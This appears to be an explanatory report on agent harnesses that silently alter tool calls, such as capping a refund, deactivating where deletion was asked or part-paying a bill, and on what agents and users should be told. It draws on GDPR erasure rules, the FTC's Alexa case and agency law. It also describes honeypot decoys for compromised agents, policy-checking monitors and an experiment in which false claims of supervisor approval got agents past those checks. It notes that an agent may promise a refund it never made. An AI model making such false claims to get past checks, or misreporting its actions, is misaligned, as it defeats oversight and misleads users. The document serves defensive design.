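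Decoys are safer where an honest agent has no reason to look. A fake password in a file that no task requires won't mislead an agent doing its job, and any use of it is good evidence of a problem. If there is strong evidence that an agent is compromised, the harness can stop the session and withdraw the agent's access. Security staff who want to observe the attacker can continue the session in an isolated copy of the system that has no real customers or connection to the shop's records.

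A less drastic option is to disclose the substitution, including both calls and the permitted next steps, but not the number or condition that triggered it. This works for a fraud score, because the harness can report "payment held for review; not sent" without revealing which features of the payment raised the score.

Hiding the limit doesn't work for the shop's refund, because the customer receives $500, which is the limit. The shop could hide it by sending every excessive request to a manager and paying nothing in the meantime, but the customer would lose the immediate partial refund. Even then, anyone who can make enough requests will gradually learn which amounts go through, so the harness has to limit repeated attempts and count them across conversations.

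Withholding the reason can also make the agent less useful, as generic refusals did in the AgentDyn experiment. The loss might be smaller if the notice still listed useful next steps, but Summers and colleagues didn't test that version. A company should probably withhold a threshold only when knowing it would help someone get around the check. It should also assume that customers may see any notice, since an honest agent may quote it to a customer who asks why her refund is short.

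### Whether developers should be truthful to AI systems

Disclosure can also be defended on grounds of honesty, whatever its effect on security. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describes the character and values the company wants its models to have, says that Anthropic cares about being honest with Claude and hopes Claude can trust it when it counts.

Under the constitution, Anthropic weighs this commitment to honesty against other needs in training and deployment, such as testing Claude in artificial scenarios that would be too dangerous or impractical to stage for real. The commitment binds Anthropic, not a shop that builds an agent on Claude. Anthropic also doesn't seem to consider every undisclosed change dishonest, because its developer guide includes silent rewriting as a normal option.

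Part of the argument is ethical. If AI systems have interests that matter morally, deceiving them may wrong them, though Anthropic says it is uncertain whether Claude has any moral status. The practical part doesn't depend on moral status. A developer sometimes needs a model to believe a true statement, such as that a server is live and belongs to someone else, and a model that has often received false results from its tools has less reason to believe it.

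This argument applies most strongly to false results. If a harness pays $500 but reports $900, the model has a false statement to act on. A harness that cleans up a file path and returns the real outcome only omits the change, so the model can still rely on what it reads. Decoys deliberately mislead the model, which is another reason to keep them where only a compromised agent is likely to find them.

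## What users assume was done, and what they need to be told

A false tool result can mislead the user as well as the model. An agent that wrongly believes it paid $900 will tell the user so, and it can't correct a substitution it doesn't know about. The user probably won't check, because she delegated the task to avoid doing it herself.

Telling the agent about a substitution lets it report accurately but doesn't guarantee that it will, and checks on tool calls don't cover what the agent tells the user. Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *POLICYGUARD*, describe a second language model that reviews each call that would change data. They point out that it wouldn't catch an agent that promises a refund without calling the refund tool. LeanGuard, the policy checker by Sankar and colleagues, doesn't check the agent's messages either. For important changes, the harness should therefore send the user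 its own receipt, such as "Paid $500 of $900. $400 is still due on Friday."

### A request to erase data

The shop's customer asks the agent to delete her account and all her data. The harness runs `deactivate` and returns "success", and the agent tells her that her data is gone.

If the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies, that message could hide a breach of the law. Article 17 gives people a right to have their personal data erased in six situations. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the authorities that enforce the GDPR, lists them in *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026). Two could easily apply here, because the shop may no longer need the data for its original purpose, or the customer may withdraw the consent that was the shop's only legal basis for using it. The others cover successful objections, unlawful use,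 a legal duty to erase, and data that online services collected from children on the basis of consent.

The right has exceptions. For instance, the shop can keep data it needs to meet a legal obligation or defend a legal claim. The dispute over her missing $400 might justify keeping the payment record, but probably not her browsing history.

The shop normally has one month to deal with the request, plus up to two more if it tells her about the delay. If it refuses, it has to explain why and tell her she can complain to a data protection authority or go to court. A soft delete with a 90-day retention period, the default in Azure Key Vault, would keep the data well past the first month.

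In 2025, 32 authorities examined how organisations handle erasure requests, and 764 organisations answered their questionnaire. According to the EDPB, a few authorities found organisations that let people delete their profile or app but kept the account data in internal systems. These organisations seemed to think that closing the account satisfied the request. A harness that silently replaces `delete` with `deactivate` likewise treats closing an account as erasing its data.

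The soft delete itself may still be useful. While an organisation decides whether to grant a request, the EDPB suggests that it could restrict the use of the data. A soft delete could serve this purpose if it also stops staff and other software from using what remains. The agent could then tell the customer:

> We have closed your account and stopped using your data. We will erase it by 3 March, except for the record of your disputed refund, which we need until the claim is settled. If you disagree, you can complain to your data protection authority or go to court.

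The EDPB lists software that automatically creates proof of deletion among its examples of good practice. With substitution, this proof has to be based on what the database shows after the erasure. If it were based on the agent's request, the shop would certify that it had erased data it still held.

### Amazon and the Alexa recordings

In 2023, the US government sued Amazon on behalf of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, partly because deleting a voice recording removed less than users thought. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Relief* (2023) describes how Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, saved each spoken request as an audio file and a transcript. Until mid-2019, when a user deleted a recording, Amazon deleted the audio but kept the transcript and used it to improve its products. The play button and the text disappeared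 from the user's screen, which suggested that Amazon had deleted both files.

The complaint also says Amazon kept copies of users' location data in secondary storage that deletion requests didn't reach. Amazon discovered this in February 2018 and wrongly marked it as fixed that October. After a fix in September 2019, it kept finding deletion errors until early 2022. The FTC says Amazon never told the affected users.

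Amazon settled, so these claims were not tested at trial. Fortune (2023) reported a penalty of $25 million, which also covered Amazon's practice of keeping children's recordings indefinitely. According to a summary by the law firm Willkie (2023), the order requires Amazon to delete information when users ask and to give clear notice of what it keeps and deletes. It also bars Amazon from using the deleted information to develop its products.

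Amazon profited from the transcripts, whereas a shop might use soft deletes only to protect customers from an agent's mistakes. That is a better motive, but the complaint's definition of deception covers misrepresentations and deceptive omissions of important facts, and doesn't mention motive. The complaint also argues that the practice was unfair because users couldn't find out whether Amazon had fully carried out their requests. The shop's customers couldn't find out either. The shop would also struggle to blame the agent's false belief, since the shop's own harness created it.

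### A bill that stays partly unpaid

A user's personal assistant agent has access to her bank account. On Monday she asks it to pay her $900 electricity bill, which is due on Friday. The harness limits payments to $500, so it pays $500 and returns "success". The agent tells her it has paid the bill.

| Response to the $900 request | What the user learns on Monday | Position after Friday |
|---|---|---|
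| Silent substitution | "Your bill is paid." | $400 overdue, plus any late fee |
| Announced substitution, passed on to her | "$500 paid; $400 due Friday." | Nothing due, if she pays the rest |
| Denial with feedback, passed on to her | "I couldn't pay this bill." | Nothing due, if she pays it herself |

If she has the money and would act on a warning, silent substitution leaves her worse off than a refusal, even though the harness paid more than half the bill. The partial payment helps her only if she learns about the rest in time. A notice on Monday gives her four days to pay, but a log entry she reads next month comes too late. The harness should therefore notify her early enough to meet her deadline, which may mean before the agent finishes its other tasks.

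### What a human agent would have to say

A human assistant who paid $500 of a $900 bill would normally have to say so. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) quotes the relevant rule from section 8.11 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law on people who act for others. A human agent must make a reasonable effort to tell the principal, the person the agent acts for, any facts the agent knows or should know, if they matter to the agent's duties or the agent knows the principal would want them. California Civil Code § 2020 likewise requires agents to use "ordinary diligence" to keep their principals informed of what they do.

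*Governing AI Agents* uses agency law as an analogy for thinking about AI agents, without claiming that the law applies to them. Under the Restatement, a computer program is a tool of the person who uses it and can't be an agent in the legal sense. The article points out that the Restatement qualifies this view with the words "at present" and that scholars disagree about it.

The article also raises the question of what it would mean for an AI agent to "know" a fact it has to disclose. Silent substitution avoids some of that difficulty, because the agent has no information about the change, while the harness has an exact record of it. The analogy therefore suggests that whoever runs the harness should tell the user about the change.

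Whom an agent would have to inform also depends on who its principal is. The personal assistant acts for the woman with the electricity bill, so she would be its principal. The shop's agent acts for the shop, so a duty modelled on section 8.11 would require it to inform the shop, not the customer, who is legally a third party. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) stresses that agency law also has rules for third parties, which depend largely on what the third party knows about the agency relationship. For the erasure request, the GDPR and consumer law give the customer stronger protection.

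### Whether approving $900 covers $500

If the assistant had asked before paying and the user had approved a $900 payment, LeanGuard would not let the harness use that approval for a $500 payment. When a call needs approval, LeanGuard prepares a proposal that specifies the action, its arguments, the account or order concerned, and the details shown to the user. The proposal also includes a fingerprint of the data the permission depends on. The approval works once, and only for a call that matches the proposal. If that data changes before the call runs, the harness has to ask again.

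The same rule applies to LeanGuard's own repairs, so if the policy requires approval, the user has to approve the new arguments.

This is reasonable even for a smaller payment, because she approved the original amount for a purpose. Spending $500 instead of $900 puts less of her money at risk, but it may not achieve that purpose. The Restatement's test of a human agent's authority, which OpenCasebook's *Agency Law* quotes, covers actions "designated or implied" by the principal and actions needed to achieve the principal's objectives, as the agent reasonably understands them. A $500 room is clearly within her approval if she said "spend up to $900 on a hotel", but $500 buys her nothing if she approved $900 for a booking that requires the full amount. She would probably accept a partial payment on the electricity bill, but she might prefer to pay the whole bill from another account.

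A harness can avoid guessing by asking a broader question at the start. If A is the set of calls the user has approved and e is the executed call, the harness needs

e ∈ A

An approval for exactly $900 gives A = {pay(900)}, which doesn't contain pay(500). The approval screen could instead read, "Pay $900. If a limit prevents this, pay as much as possible, but at least $500." Then A = {pay(x) : 500 ≤ x ≤ 900}, and the agent can make the smaller payment without asking again. Similarly, according to the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), a human agent's principal can consent to either a single act or a specified type of act that would otherwise be disloyal.

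The harness also needs reliable evidence that the user agreed. Kang and colleagues classified 43 requirements in an airline's policy and found that 29 depend on the conversation or on information the agent has looked up. For example, the same booking call can be forbidden before the customer says yes and allowed afterward. A check based only on the call gives the same result in both cases, so one result must be wrong. When they removed the conversation from one version of their checker, the agent completed none of 104 attempts at tasks that required a change, compared with 26% when the conversation was included.

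Reading the conversation creates a different weakness, because people can make false claims in it. Kang and colleagues tested their main version on 24 tasks in which the agent should refuse. Without an attack, the agent succeeded in all four attempts at every task. When the user falsely claimed a supervisor's approval, the agent succeeded in all four attempts at 21 of the 24 tasks.

LeanGuard's design avoids this by taking approvals from a separate screen that the agent doesn't control. But its proof doesn't cover turning ordinary conversation into an approval record. In the experiments, another language model simulated the screen, and Sankar and colleagues found that it sometimes recorded approvals incorrectly. A real system should show the user the exact tool call and have them press a button to approve it.

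### Keeping a record of both calls

If the woman with the electricity bill later disputes the payment, the bank needs to establish what she asked for, what the agent requested and what the harness paid. An ordinary payment record contains only what the harness paid.

Tallam proposes a fuller evidence record, which the system creates for every decision, including those that change a call:

e(a) = ⟨Π, D(a), C, R, χ, μ⟩

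For the shop's $900 refund, the parts would contain roughly this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Π | Who delegated the task to whom, and what each was allowed to do |
| D(a) | The decision to change `refund(900)` to `refund(500)` |
| C | The rule behind the decision, here the $500 limit |
| R | Whether each part of the system that enforces the decision carried it out |
| χ | Identifiers that link the record to the original request and later steps |
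| μ | A cryptographic seal that reveals any later change to the record |

Tallam notes that a record of outcomes alone would miss such interventions. This is especially important in Tallam's Modify step, where the agent continues as if the changed call had been the original, so the evidence record may be the only place that still shows the $900 request. For payments, the shop should also store the amount the payment system confirmed, because R covers only whether the system carried out its instructions.

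The records form a chain, so anyone who checks it can detect a missing or reordered entry. Corrections go into new records that refer to the old ones. These permanent records help in a dispute, but a record of a deletion request could preserve the data the customer wanted deleted. Tallam allows the system to redact a field before sealing the record. The shop could store an internal reference in place of her name and address, though it would also have to erase whatever links the reference to her. Once old records expire, the shop can keep only the cryptographic proofs needed to check the rest of the chain.

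When PolicyGuard's checker blocks a call, by contrast, the software removes the agent's request from the recorded run and sends the agent an error message with advice, which is also left out of the run. As Kang and colleagues put it, the call "never happened" as far as the recorded run shows. Only the checker's separate log records the block.

Leaving blocked calls out of the main record makes some sense for a benchmark, because they never reached the airline's database. But someone who reads only that record would get a misleading picture of the agent. In the airline tests with GPT 5.4, the checker blocked 44% of 247 attempted changes, so about 109 attempts are missing from the record. Kang and colleagues therefore count attempts and executed calls separately, and warn that mixing the two gives wrong results.

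PolicyGuard refuses calls without replacing them, so its main record at least shows the calls that ran. If a harness that substitutes calls also removed the original requests from its main record, the record would show a $500 refund as if the agent had chosen it. A company investigating complaints about short refunds would then blame the agent for the harness's decision.

### When to tell the user

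A harness can't ask the user about every file path it rewrites, but it should tell her if a bill wasn't paid, so that she doesn't have to discover it in a log. When to tell her depends on what she could lose by finding out late and whether anyone can still undo the change.

| When to tell the user | When this applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Before the action | The replacement is hard to undo and she might choose something else, or her approval doesn't cover it | Paying $500 toward a booking that requires $900 |
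| At once | She could lose money, data, rights or time if she doesn't act soon | Paying $500 of a $900 bill due on Friday |
| In the final report | The result differs from her request, but she loses nothing by learning this at the end | Saving a report in a different folder |
| In the log only | She gets what she asked for | Rewriting a file path in standard form |

The log should record the change in every case. If more than one row fits, the harness should use the earliest notice. If the harness needs an answer before it acts and the user doesn't respond, it should hold or refuse the call.

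Tallam's classification of actions by whether the system can reverse them is a useful start, but reversibility alone would give the wrong answer for the erasure request. The shop can easily reverse `deactivate`, so by that test a log entry might be enough, but the customer is harmed because her data still exists. She should learn this at once, along with when the data will actually be erased and why any part of it will be kept.

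The right level of disclosure can also change during a task. A time limit on a command belongs in the log if the command finishes in time, but if the limit stops the user's build, she needs to be told. A $2 cut to one payment may be trivial, but the same cut to 500 payments leaves $1,000 unpaid, so the harness should add up related changes and apply the rule to the total.

### The risk of too many notices

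A user who gets dozens of notices a day may stop reading them, and one who has to approve every change may start pressing "yes" automatically. Either could then miss an important notice, such as one about an electricity bill. This is a good reason to limit notices, but not to hide the important ones.

The graded rule already removes most notices to the user. Suppose a coding agent writes 200 files to a redirected folder, the harness adds time limits to 40 commands without stopping any of them, and one email that a colleague needs today is waiting for approval. The user gets an immediate message about the email and a line in the final report saying which folder the files are in. The time limits are recorded in the log.

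Asking questions also takes time, though perhaps less than developers fear. In the airline tests by Kang and colleagues, tasks that required a change took about 18 to 23 conversation turns without the checker, depending on the model. The main version of the checker added 1.7 to 3.8 turns, including its own interventions. The customers were simulated, so the tests can't measure how quickly real people would lose patience.

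Users can also choose to hear less. The American Law Institute rule on consent doesn't require a human agent to disclose facts the principal has said she doesn't want to know. By analogy, a user could tell her assistant not to mention payment differences below $5, or to report all file changes once a day. She should make that choice herself for a specific type of change, and be able to reverse it. She wouldn't learn from a general sentence in the terms of service, such as "we may modify your agent's actions", that her electricity bill could stay partly unpaid.
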